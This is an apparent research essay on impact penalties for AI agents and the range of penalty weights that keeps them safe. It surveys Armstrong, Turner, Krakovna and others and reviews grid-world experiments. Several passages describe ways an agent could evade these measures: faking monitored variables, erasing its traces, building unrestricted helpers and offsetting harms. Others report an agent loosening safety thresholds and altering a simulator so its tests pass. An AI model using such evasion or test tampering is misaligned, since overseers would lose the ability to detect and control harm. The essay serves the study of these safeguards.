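Chaos affects coarse variables too. A small cause can decide, for example, whether a hurricane hits Florida. Armstrong deals with this by having the AI calculate probabilities before it compares acting with not acting. Suppose the AI knows that its action will send a hurricane somewhere different but has no idea where. If it directly estimated how much the two futures differ, it would find a large impact. Instead, it estimates the probability of a hurricane in each place if it acts and if it doesn't, then subtracts. Each place has the same probability either way, so the impact is close to zero.

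In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Christiano offered a model of why this should work. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million small events occur, one of which is a sneeze. Someone who knew all the other events would know that the sneeze determines whether the hurricane forms. For anyone slightly unsure about many of them, the chance of a hurricane is almost exactly 50% with or without the sneeze. The sneeze's effect on that chance shrinks exponentially as the number of uncertain events grows. If the AI can predict each of a thousand events with 99% confidence, the sneeze changes the probability of a hurricane by less than two parts in a billion.

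The commenter wedrifid objected that this 50% reflects only the observer's ignorance, since in the actual world the sneeze either prevents the hurricane or doesn't. Christiano replied that the penalty refers to the AI's beliefs, so the AI's ignorance is what counts. He conceded that this causes huge problems, because designers would need access to those beliefs and the resulting system might not be stable.

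The same action can therefore have very different impacts for different agents. If an AI could predict each of the thousand events with 99.999% confidence, the sneeze would change the hurricane's probability by 98 percentage points. Christiano thought such complete knowledge of a chaotic system was outlandish, but some large consequences are much easier to foresee than the weather, as wedrifid's energy example illustrated.

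An impact measure can also miss real harm when the agent doesn't know whom it will affect. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will certainly kill a hundred people in a large country, but the agent can't tell which hundred. If the list of variables includes only the fate of each individual, no single person's chance of dying changes much, and a formula that takes the largest change in any one variable gives the poison a very low score. Including the number of deaths makes the change easy to predict, but the designer has to think of the right totals in advance.

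An agent may also be wrong about its own situation. Suppose the factory agent is 90% sure that it is in a simulation with no real steel, and it discounts its impacts accordingly. Every score falls to a tenth of its previous value, so the band moves up from 0.056–0.5 to 0.56–5. The catastrophe still has ten times the useful plan's impact, but an agent with a weight of 0.2 now takes the steel. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models, which had broken into real outside systems during security tests, tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. The assessment is not about impact penalties, but one can infer that an agent reasoning this way would also underestimate its own impact.

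A measure probably has to rely on the agent's beliefs, since no agent can observe the whole world. Nayebi's design for correctable agents also bases its AUP-style penalty on what the agent believes, and the design's guarantees cover settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

### Making the world look unchanged

Even an agent that predicts perfectly can lower its score in the way Yudkowsky feared, by using its power to keep the listed variables at the values they would have had without it. Armstrong's early list included each country's GDP and the number of cat pictures people view each minute. He acknowledged that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos without changing either. More plausibly, it would control whatever instruments it uses to measure them.

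Offsetting can also lead an AI to cause harm even when its task is good. An AI that cured cancer could reduce its penalty by killing enough people to bring the death rate back up. An AI that expected more tasks might take control of the weather during the first one, so that its later actions couldn't disturb the weather.

Suppose the factory agent can seize the steel and then fake everything on the list, and this plan has an impact of 0.5, compared with 1 for the useful plan. The catastrophe now has a higher task score and a lower impact than the useful plan, so the agent won't choose to improve the production line at any weight. Before, the agent was idle at every weight above 0.5, but it will carry out this new plan at any weight below 2. A designer who gradually lowers the weight will see the agent go straight from idleness to the takeover.

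Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables on their list to any values it wanted. They want the measure to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes, and they expect evasion to get harder quickly as the list grows, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. The measure must therefore register disruption along the way as well as the final result. Armstrong's earlier idea of scoring a plan by its largest deviation at any moment would do this if the takeover disturbs a variable on the list before the AI can control that variable.

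Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures seems more vulnerable to a cover-up. It treats an action as low impact if nobody could tell afterward whether it had happened. Their example is an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. For an AI, they imagine collecting all the information in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years ahead, and revealing a random sample of it to an ideal reasoner. The smaller the sample the reasoner needs to find strong evidence of whether the AI was on, the higher the impact. An AI that had remade the world would probably leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample would be enough. But the penalty also gives the AI a reason to erase its traces, and the measure covers only what remains at that later time.

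Offsetting is mainly a problem when the measure compares the present world with one in which the agent never acted. The AUP penalty that Turner and colleagues tested compares each action with doing nothing for one step, so once the agent has cured cancer, both outcomes in every later comparison include the cure. Killing people would then add to the penalty instead of canceling the earlier one. But an agent that is doing nothing receives no penalty, whatever its earlier actions go on to cause.

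### Building a helper

Armstrong found a way for an agent to exploit this. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot in a grid world earns its task score when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, getting a robot onto a red button. Each step of delay reduces the reward for that goal by 10%, so the robot's attainable utility is 0.43 when the red button is eight steps away. A step toward the red button raises this to 0.48, so the robot incurs a penalty.

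The robot builds a helper from parts within reach and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. The robot's quickest way to reach the red button is still to walk there itself, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43 throughout the construction. Because the helper waits two turns, it can't interfere with that walk, so switching it on has no measured impact either. From then on the robot does nothing, which incurs no penalty, while the helper can go anywhere.

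In an earlier version of the example, some squares give a robot the power to teleport anywhere. The penalty keeps the robot away from them, but the helper goes straight to one.

In the factory, the agent could build a helper and leave it to seize the steel. If this plan's measured impact falls to 0.01, the agent prefers it to the useful plan at every weight, and to doing nothing at any weight below 100.

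The result is less extreme if the measure compares each situation with one in which the agent never acted. In Armstrong's grid for this case, a short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, and a long corridor stays away from it. With a heavy penalty, the robot would have to take the long corridor, but a helper can take the short one. This is because the measure counts only what the robot itself could achieve, and the robot is no closer to the red button when the helper is one step from it.

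This avoids the penalty because the helper doesn't obey orders, so the robot has given up control. If the robot could shout "go south", it could get the red button pressed on the next turn, and its attainable utility would jump.

The helper is still restricted in this version. It can't head for the red button, because the robot could then get the reward for that goal just by waiting. As Armstrong puts it, the penalty forbids the robot to gain the ability to change certain things, while the helper only has to avoid changing them. The helper can become very powerful as long as it doesn't change those things, so the penalty on power has in effect become a penalty on changes in the world, similar to the one based on coarse variables.

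To count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, the formula would need a definition of a helper. Armstrong replaces the helper with a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder, or a machine whose program fixes its route, decided to turn south.

The agent may not need a helper. The measure depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent can lower its score by restricting its future actions. For example, if the robot disables its ability to turn while walking, it can walk past the red button without ever being able to step on it.

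Armstrong was surprised to find that an agent can't use a helper to become weaker than a penalty on lost abilities allows. This part of the penalty gives some protection against side effects, but not against a takeover. When the measure penalizes both gains and losses for a large set of goals, the helper has to satisfy many conditions at once, and Armstrong's toy examples don't establish that a real agent could always arrange this. One reader suggested that spending time building a general-purpose helper might leave an agent less able to achieve its auxiliary goals, which would trigger the penalty. Armstrong expects an intelligent agent to find a way around the penalty, since a human has already found several, and notes that a plan using the helper only needs a lower penalty score than doing the same thing openly, not a score of zero.

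### Penalizing gains at the agent's own goal

Turner had already noticed a similar loophole. If the only auxiliary goal is survival, the measure tracks how long the agent could stay switched on. This is a fairly good proxy for power, because resources and control over people help an agent survive. But the agent could build a machine that monitors its behavior and cuts its lifespan back to the original length if it starts pursuing survival. It could then become far better at its real task, and gain a great deal of power over people, without becoming better at surviving.

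In 2020, Turner proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and measuring how well the agent could achieve its own goal. An agent seeks power because power helps with that goal, so the measure directly tracks the reason for seeking power. An agent that makes paperclips might find a way to get better at making them without getting better at an auxiliary goal such as surviving, but any improvement at making paperclips would raise its score on the new measure.

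Turner also gave a mathematical reason. Let V be the highest total task score the agent could get from its current situation if it ignored the penalty. The penalty can only lower the score, so the best penalized total can't be higher than V. If the designer keeps V from rising, the agent can't become much better at its penalized objective either. The penalized total could still rise to V, but Turner did not think this was a big problem.

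The final version of the formula, with the weight λ left out, is

**I(action) = max(V after action − V after nothing, 0) / (V now − Q(nothing))**

In the numerator, the agent compares the V it expects after taking the action with the V it expects after doing nothing for one step. Q(nothing) is the total task score the agent could get by doing nothing for one step and then pursuing its goal as well as possible.

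The numerator leaves out whatever the agent earns during the step, so the agent can collect a reward already within reach without being penalized. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking immediate rewards is safe. The formula also ignores losses, because a cautious agent will often pass up chances to improve its position and Turner did not want to penalize it for that.

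Turner used two versions of the denominator. The first was Q(nothing), the value of inaction, but dividing by it makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful. Changes in attainable score are also a poor guide to changes in power, because later gains take more and more resources. Turner thought that an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, while getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people.

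If the measure used only the size of the change, the harmless improvement would score 0.4 and the takeover would add 0.09. The catastrophe's total would be 0.49, only about 1.2 times the score of the improvement alone.

With a highly capable agent, V might barely change. V depends on the best plan available, which may include breaking out of confinement, so even locking the agent in a box would hardly reduce it. The difference between acting now and waiting one step is then tiny, and so is the penalty. To correct for this, Turner divides this difference by V now − Q(nothing), the amount the agent loses by wasting a step. If the agent loses 0.001 by wasting a step, and an action leaves it 0.001 better off than waiting, the impact is 1. If it loses nothing by wasting a step, the divisor is zero, so Turner has the agent do nothing.

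Turner did not prove that this formula scores catastrophes much higher than useful plans, as the theorem requires.

### Objections to the new formula

The rescaling makes it harder to tell a catastrophe from ordinary work. Unless it brings an immediate reward, each step along the agent's best route to its goal has an impact of about 1, whether the step is reaching for a piece of wire or hiring an army. A takeover might still score higher because it takes more steps, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Turner later agreed that it was strange to penalize an agent for moving toward its objective.

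Rohin Shah asked what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner replied with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. Turner also distinguished between making ten paperclips a day and making the same number while secretly controlling a conglomerate that could make millions. In the second case, the manager has gained a great deal of power.

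Shah was unsure what the rule would forbid. The manager might repair broken machines, make the workers stay longer or find steel with fewer defects, and any of these could count as an increase in capacity. Shah also asked how the rule would apply to curing cancer. Turner thought these were good questions but still believed there was a natural concept behind the example. However, a strict reading would rule out even the useful plan in the factory, which is to improve the production line.

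Victoria Krakovna argued that the proposal pits the task score directly against the penalty. In a simplified case, each plan's impact would equal the task score it puts within reach. The useful plan would then have a score and an impact of 0.5, and the catastrophe would have a score and an impact of 1. The agent would do nothing at any penalty weight above 1 and choose the catastrophe at any weight below 1, so no range of weights would be safe. Krakovna expected the actual formula to behave similarly. She proposed a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The test would show whether any weight makes the agent choose the first option.

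Krakovna also doubted that limiting a powerful agent's power is enough to protect people from it. Suppose an AI designs new viruses in a laboratory, and one escapes through carelessness and kills most of humanity. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, so the formula counts it as having no impact. Reading a biology textbook does help, so the formula penalizes that. The AI has no reason to cause the pandemic, but the penalty gives it no reason to take precautions. Turner had designed the formula for superintelligent agents, which might cause large impacts mainly by seeking power, and accepted that it was unsuitable for preventing ordinary side effects.

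Building on an observation by a commenter named Ofer, Armstrong showed that a helper can defeat this formula too. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build the helper. It arranges that if it finishes on turn 10, the helper will spend one turn holding the agent back before starting on the goal. If the agent finishes on turn 11, the helper will start immediately. The helper starts on the goal at the same time either way, so the agent loses nothing by pausing construction for a turn. Continuing to build is therefore no better than doing nothing for that turn, and each step of construction has zero impact. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

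If an agent can do this, the designer has no useful value to put into the theorem for I_cat, the minimum impact of any catastrophe. Armstrong traced the problem to the same source as before. V also depends on what the agent could do later, and the agent can restrict its own future actions. Turner largely agreed.

Turner and Armstrong differed on whether anyone would find a fix. Turner had solved several earlier problems by changing the formula and would have been surprised if this one could not be solved. Armstrong had spent years building impact measures and breaking them, and felt that they all fail for the same reason, but could not say what it was. Turner later thought that penalizing gains at the agent's own goal was worse than penalizing average gains across many goals, even though a helper can also get around the penalty on average gains. He also thought it somewhat more likely than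 not that the problem has no clean solution.

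## How much task score a catastrophe offers

Suppose someone finds an impact measure with none of these loopholes, and every catastrophe has ten times the impact of useful work. The agent will still choose a catastrophe if that raises its task score enough. A safe range of penalty strengths exists only when the gap in impact is larger than the gap in task score, so the designer also needs a reason to think that a takeover would add little to the score.

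### Rescaling a score and capping it

When Donald Hobson raised a plan with a utility of 10^1000, TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1. Whether this removes the problem depends on how the designer gets the score into that range.

One way is to divide every score by the largest one. Hobson's plan then scores 1, and a job that used to score 1,000 scores 10^−997. The division shrinks both scores by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged, and a safe band would still require an impact gap of more than 10^997.

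The other way is to cap the score. If the factory's owner counts paperclips only up to a daily quota, filling the quota and converting a continent into paperclips both score 1. This removes Hobson's problem, but only if ordinary work gets reasonably close to the quota.

Suppose the quota is twenty times what the improved production line can make. The useful plan then scores 0.05, while the catastrophe scores 1 and, as usual, has ten times the impact.

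| Plan | u | I | λ = 0.11 | λ = 0.09 | λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.05 | 1 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | −0.1 | **0.1** | **0.6** |

As the weight falls below 0.1, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to seizing the steel. The useful plan beats inaction only once the weight is below 0.05, and by then the catastrophe is half a point ahead. With these scores, a safe band would exist only if the catastrophe had more than twenty times the useful plan's impact.

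### A score that modest work nearly fills

Armstrong and Levinstein address this by requiring that a score near the maximum be fairly easy to reach. If the owner lowers the quota until the improved production line scores 0.95, seizing the world's steel can add only 0.05. The safe band of penalty strengths then runs from 0.0056 to 0.95, a 171-fold range, although the catastrophe still has ten times the impact of the useful plan, the same ratio that left no safe band before. A catastrophe with just 6% more impact than the useful plan would still leave a narrow band.

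This helps the catastrophe gap argument, because the designer writes the task score and can choose the quota, while no one controls how much power a takeover requires.

A quota does not remove every reason to seek power, since an agent can always try to become more certain that it has met the quota. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, the AI scores 1 for making at least one paperclip. A commenter noted that making a second one raises the probability that the first was real, and Armstrong was happy with that. A reader of the research organization Forethought's newsletter described a much worse case, in which an AI finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to be sure it measured the result correctly.

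An agent with a quota and no penalty might seize resources to make success more certain, because the extra certainty raises its expected score and seizing the resources doesn't lower it. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the factory agent loses 0.9 more by seizing the steel than by improving the production line, while perfect certainty would add at most 0.05 to its task score.

The remedy is much harder to apply to difficult tasks. Suppose an AI scores 1 for curing a disease and 0 otherwise. Careful work in one laboratory has a 5% chance of success, while an agent that took over every laboratory on Earth would be almost sure to succeed. The expected scores are 0.05 and nearly 1, so a tenfold gap again leaves the band empty. The designer could give full marks for a more modest result, such as one well-run experiment, but would then have to work out which experiments lead to a cure.

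Giving credit for intermediate steps is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which a reward function slightly conflates what people want with what is only useful for getting it. An agent that optimizes this reward performs poorly on the true one. In the factory, the owner might add 0.001 to the score for each ton of steel in stock, because a well-stocked factory rarely has to stop. If this bonus has no limit, seizing a billion tons earns a million points regardless of the paperclip quota, so the upper limit has to apply to the whole score.

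### Plans that only a hard limit selects

The hard limit on impact that Hobson preferred would also help when useful work scores low. TurnTrout proves that any plan an agent would choose at some penalty weight is also one it would choose under some hard limit. But some plans it would choose under a hard limit are not chosen at any weight, because, in the post's words, "sometimes there's too much penalty for not enough score." For example, a hard limit can select the useful plan that scores 0.05, which no weight selects.

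Weighted sums can miss some options, a general weakness known in multi-objective optimization, the study of how to trade several goals against each other. Researchers in that field find the missed options by setting a limit on one goal and optimizing the other.

TurnTrout notes that, ignoring plans that others dominate, the buffer under a hard limit depends only on the ratio of the first catastrophe's impact to the first reasonable plan's impact. If that ratio is 10, the buffer is 9 whether the reasonable plan's task score is 0.05 or 0.95.

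Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, makes a related case for absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they might produce. An AI that attempts mass murder might have correctly calculated that this maximizes expected value, but it is more likely to be severely misaligned. Similarly, the calculated utility of 10^1000 for Hobson's plan is probably a sign that something is wrong with the score, and an agent with a hard limit would not act on it.

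The drawback of a hard limit is that the agent has no reason to stay well below it. With a limit of 9, the factory agent would switch from the useful plan to one with an impact of 8.9 to gain a thousandth of a point. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the same switch would add 0.79 to its penalty. A designer who uses a hard limit therefore has to be confident that any impact below the limit is safe.

### Small chances of catastrophe

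A wide gap in impact between ordinary and catastrophic outcomes doesn't create a similar gap between plans. Most plans, like the one that skips a safety check, are gambles, so their average impact can fall anywhere between the two.

Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on fixed goals, describe how an agent might take such a gamble. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes raise the reward immediately, but the catastrophic blackout they risk may never happen.

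In the factory, at a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a guaranteed catastrophe is one point. A 1% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.01 to the penalty, so the agent will accept that risk for a slightly larger gain in task score. A hard limit on average impact has the same weakness. With a limit of 1.5, the agent could add a 5% risk of catastrophe to the useful plan, and its average impact would be only 1.45. Limiting the worst possible impact instead would forbid nearly everything, since almost any plan has some tiny chance of ending in disaster.

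To find how large the gap must be for the agent to refuse small risks, suppose a shortcut adds δ to the useful plan's score and a probability p of catastrophe. The average impact rises by p(I_c − I_s), so the agent refuses the shortcut if λp(I_c − I_s) is greater than δ. The weight also has to stay below u_s / I_s, or the agent does nothing. Some weight satisfies both conditions only if

**I_c / I_s > 1 + δ / (p × u_s)**

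The table applies this to a shortcut that adds 0.01 to the factory plan's score of 0.5. The middle column assumes the designer has set the weight as high as possible, just under 0.5.

| Added risk of catastrophe | Gap needed at the highest usable weight | Gap needed at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 201 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,001 | 100,001 |

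Very small risks matter if the agent takes them often. An agent that accepts a one-in-10,000 risk every day has about a 31% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. A tenfold gap may be enough to stop an agent from deliberately seizing power, but it is far too small to stop it from cutting corners in ways that carry such small risks.

A task score that is easy to satisfy also helps here, because a shortcut can add at most the score still missing. If the useful plan scores 0.999, the gap needed to refuse a one-in-10,000 risk falls from 201 to about 11.

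A designer might instead try to widen the gap by giving catastrophes far higher impact scores, but this also raises the penalty on useful plans that carry an unavoidable risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe scores 20,001 and even the most careful way of improving the production line has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one. The useful plan's average impact is then 21, and the agent stays idle at any weight above 0.024.

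Some measures can't give catastrophes such high scores. Another commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* warned that an obvious penalty, based on how much two probability distributions overlap, could rate a plan with "a small probability of a huge impact" as low impact. Armstrong's penalty in that post is again a sum of changes in probability, so it doesn't depend on how bad the new outcomes are. The sum can't exceed 2, and a 1% chance of any disaster adds at most 0.02.

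### Why the best-scoring outcome might be a catastrophe

So far, we have assumed that the catastrophe has the highest task score. The theorem in Marklund and colleagues' paper on fixed goals gives conditions under which a designer should expect this.

In their model, each possible outcome has a true value to the designer, between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent an imperfect reward function, which also depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns how its choices lead to outcomes and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. To keep the expected true value at or above a safety threshold V†, the reward function must contain at least this much information about the true values:

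**information ≥ (1 / a) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)**

V̄ is the average true value that results when a capable agent pursues the best goal anyone could choose without knowing what the designer wants, and σ̄ is the spread around that average. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two biased coins are if its two inputs are their chances of landing heads. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome.

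Attainability matters because any single safe outcome the designer identifies will probably be impossible, so the reward function has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which Marklund and colleagues suppose might take terabytes to specify. A sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

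The bound is prohibitive only for extreme values. With a threshold of 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 equal to 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers because they think safe outcomes are far rarer than this.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences aren't like this, because wanting to stay alive rules out a huge number of outcomes at once. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. It would help a great deal if a designer could describe a broad group of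 acceptable outcomes, at least one of which is nearly always attainable. How worrying the result is for real goals depends largely on whether such groups exist.

The theorem allows ties, so it covers scores with a quota, where many outcomes can share the top score. An agent with no preference among those outcomes may well bring about a catastrophic one. An impact penalty would break the tie in favor of modest plans. Such a penalty can also fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the reward function uses no knowledge of the agent's particular environment beyond what can be inferred from the true values. Comparing a plan with inaction uses such knowledge. Since the theorem doesn't establish how much better a catastrophe scores, a safe range of penalty strengths could exist even where the theorem's conditions hold.

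### Limiting how far the agent strays

Marklund and colleagues' own remedy is to limit the agent's capability with a penalty that keeps the agent close to an uninformed baseline, the same penalty that is behind their Goldilocks' Law. The agent's best strategy is then to choose among plans at random, giving each a probability proportional to its baseline probability times e^(score / weight). In effect, a plan's impact is the logarithm of one over its baseline probability.

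To compare this with the factory, suppose the baseline would choose the useful plan one time in a million and the catastrophe one time in a billion. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 20.7, so the gap, which is their ratio, is only 1.5. If the catastrophe scores twice as much as the useful plan, the catastrophe becomes likely first as the weight falls. If the useful plan instead scores 0.95, it is the most likely choice over a roughly 9.5-fold range of weights.

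Unlike an impact penalty, this one limits the probability of disaster, whether deliberate or accidental. With scores between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.1, the agent's risk is at most about 22,000 times the baseline's. If the baseline risk is one in a billion, the agent's is no more than about one in 45,000. But the same limit applies to useful work, so if the baseline would choose a plan one time in a million, the agent has at most about a 2% chance of choosing it.

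The method therefore works better with a competent baseline. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often use this kind of penalty to keep a language model close to its original version during later training. They also acknowledge that limiting capability limits the value an AI can produce, and suggest that agents should keep learning what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal.

### Making extra resources worth little to the AI

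An easily satisfied task score protects people only if the AI cares about that score. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) apply a similar idea to an AI that has ended up with some other goal. They propose training AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value, whatever the AIs want them for. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to a coin flip for $100, so people could pay it to cooperate instead of rebelling.

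Payment would be impractical for an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally. If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill instead recommend aiming for the utility function

**u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)**

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α = 0.01, $394 is worth 0.98 and the entire universe is worth 1.

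Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay. Rebelling is worth 0.5, and cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating becomes better at about $394, which Thornley and MacAskill convert into a wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

Like the penalty weight, α can be too high or too low. If α is above about 0.07, the AI would steal $10 with 99% certainty rather than take a 51% chance of $394. If α is 0.000001, the AI would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which people may be able to afford for a superintelligent worker. If they can, the highest workable α is about 70,000 times the lowest. If the AI could steal $10,000 with the same certainty, the highest would be only about 70 times the lowest, which is still a wide range.

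Because the AI's utility never exceeds 1, no payment can deter it if it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be this confident, and hope to make deals with weaker ones first. Risk aversion in resources also gives an AI little reason to avoid a careless accident that doesn't affect its pay. If an AI's only goal is human welfare, risk aversion might lead it to try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse futures, so Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining risk aversion with that goal.

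Current models are much less risk-averse than an AI with α = 0.01. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much expected value a model will give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 give up about 5% at the lowest stakes, $10, and about 15% at $10 million. An AI with α = 0.01 would value a coin flip for $20 million at $69, giving up almost all of its expected value.

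Training can make an AI more risk-averse, but developers can safely train only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and tested it on astronomically large ones. The best methods raised the share of safe choices from 2% to about 70%. That is a large effect, but the model still took the gamble in many of the remaining cases, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

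Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to behave as if following a written description of a risk-averse character. On variations of the test that none of the models had trained on, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on examples in the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every favorable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. As an unintended side effect, all four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

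In a discussion of *Risk-averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said they would be surprised if anything like current techniques could make risk aversion carry over to superintelligent AI. The authors replied that they were unsure too, but thought the chances were good enough to justify trying, and somewhat better for AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

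## How wide the safe band has been in experiments

Because nobody can safely measure the band for a real catastrophe, researchers have varied the penalty weight in small simulated worlds, where the worst an agent can do is break a vase or bump into someone. A weight is in the safe band if the agent finishes its task without the side effect. Most researchers try only a handful of weights, so their results narrow down where the band's edges are but rarely locate them exactly.

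### Small grid worlds

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested AUP in five grid worlds. In one, the agent must push a crate aside to reach a goal, and the shortest route traps the crate in a corner permanently. In another, the shortest route runs into a person. The goal is worth 1 point, and the penalty covers 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

The penalty is scaled so that an impact of 1 means losing all ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. Reaching the goal has this impact because it ends the episode. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never reaches the goal when the penalty weight λ is above 1. At the default weight of 0.67, it reached the goal without jamming the crate or hitting the person, so the upper edge of the safe band is between 0.67 and 1 in both worlds. At small weights, the agent began to jam the crate.

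The lower edge varied from world to world. In a third world, the agent can get in the way of a pallet headed for a person. An agent with no penalty leaves the pallet alone, so the band there extends down to zero.

A fourth world has an off switch that ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to accept being shut down. An agent that learned by trial and error accepted shutdown only at weights above 1, presumably because the goal was no longer worth reaching. No single weight gave the best outcome in both this world and the crate world.

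This failure came from the measure, which compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With the discount rate in these tests, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still get 249, because it can disable the switch on the next step. Disabling the switch now therefore has a measured impact of 1, even though staying on and shutting down differ by 250.

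Turner and colleagues also built a planning agent that predicts what would happen if it kept doing nothing until the ninth step. With this change, a weight of 0.67 gave the best outcome in all five worlds. They suggest that a designer can apparently lower the weight until the agent becomes effective. The catastrophe gap argument relies on this search.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tried a much wider range, with eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and a task reward of 50. It compared several impact measures in three main grid worlds and reported each measure's result at its best weight, so the results show whether any of the eight weights worked, but not how wide the band was. Two measures, AUP and relative reachability, had a weight that worked in each world, as long as they compared each action with inaction from that moment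 on. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making possible states of the world harder to reach.

Some measures failed at every weight. One penalized the agent according to how hard it would be to reach the state that inaction would have produced. In a world with a box, the agent could push the box into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither route could be exactly reversed, since even pushing the box aside and then back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, so no weight could make the agent prefer the longer one. All eight weights failed, although the largest was 3,000 times the smallest.

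In another world, the penalty caused the harm. The agent walks to a goal in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a customer. An agent with no penalty usually leaves the dish alone. With a relative reachability or AUP penalty that compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. Removing the dish added no steps to the agent's route, so even a very light penalty was enough to make the agent do it.

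### A larger and less predictable game

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points by creating or removing certain patterns. Patterns made of green cells don't affect its score, and the test measures how much the agent damages them. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and trained agents with a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the share of the task the agent completed, followed by the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum possible.

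| Level type | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns | 48%, 35% | 48%, 33% | 42%, 21% | 26%, 13% | 27%, 13% |
| Removing patterns | 76%, 27% | 70%, 21% | 70%, 19% | 49%, 12% | 53%, 10% |
| Creating, with random growth | 48%, 27% | 39%, 22% | 29%, 23% | 3%, 7% | not tested |
| Removing, with random growth | 76%, 28% | 70%, 23% | 29%, 10% | 1%, 1% | not tested |

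No weight nearly eliminated the damage unless the agent also stopped working, so by a strict standard there was no safe band. A looser standard might require the agent to complete at least 80% as much as it would with no penalty, while doing at least a quarter less damage. In the two level types without random growth, a weight of 1 meets this standard but 0.5 and 1.5 do not, so the upper end of the band is less than three times the lower end. Wainwright and Eckersley also considered 1 a good compromise for these two tasks, though they called the agents' safety "still quite poor".

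None of the tested weights meets the standard in levels with random growth, where yellow cells keep appearing by themselves. The agent loses points as these cells move the board away from its starting state. In the removal levels, a weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed the new growth.

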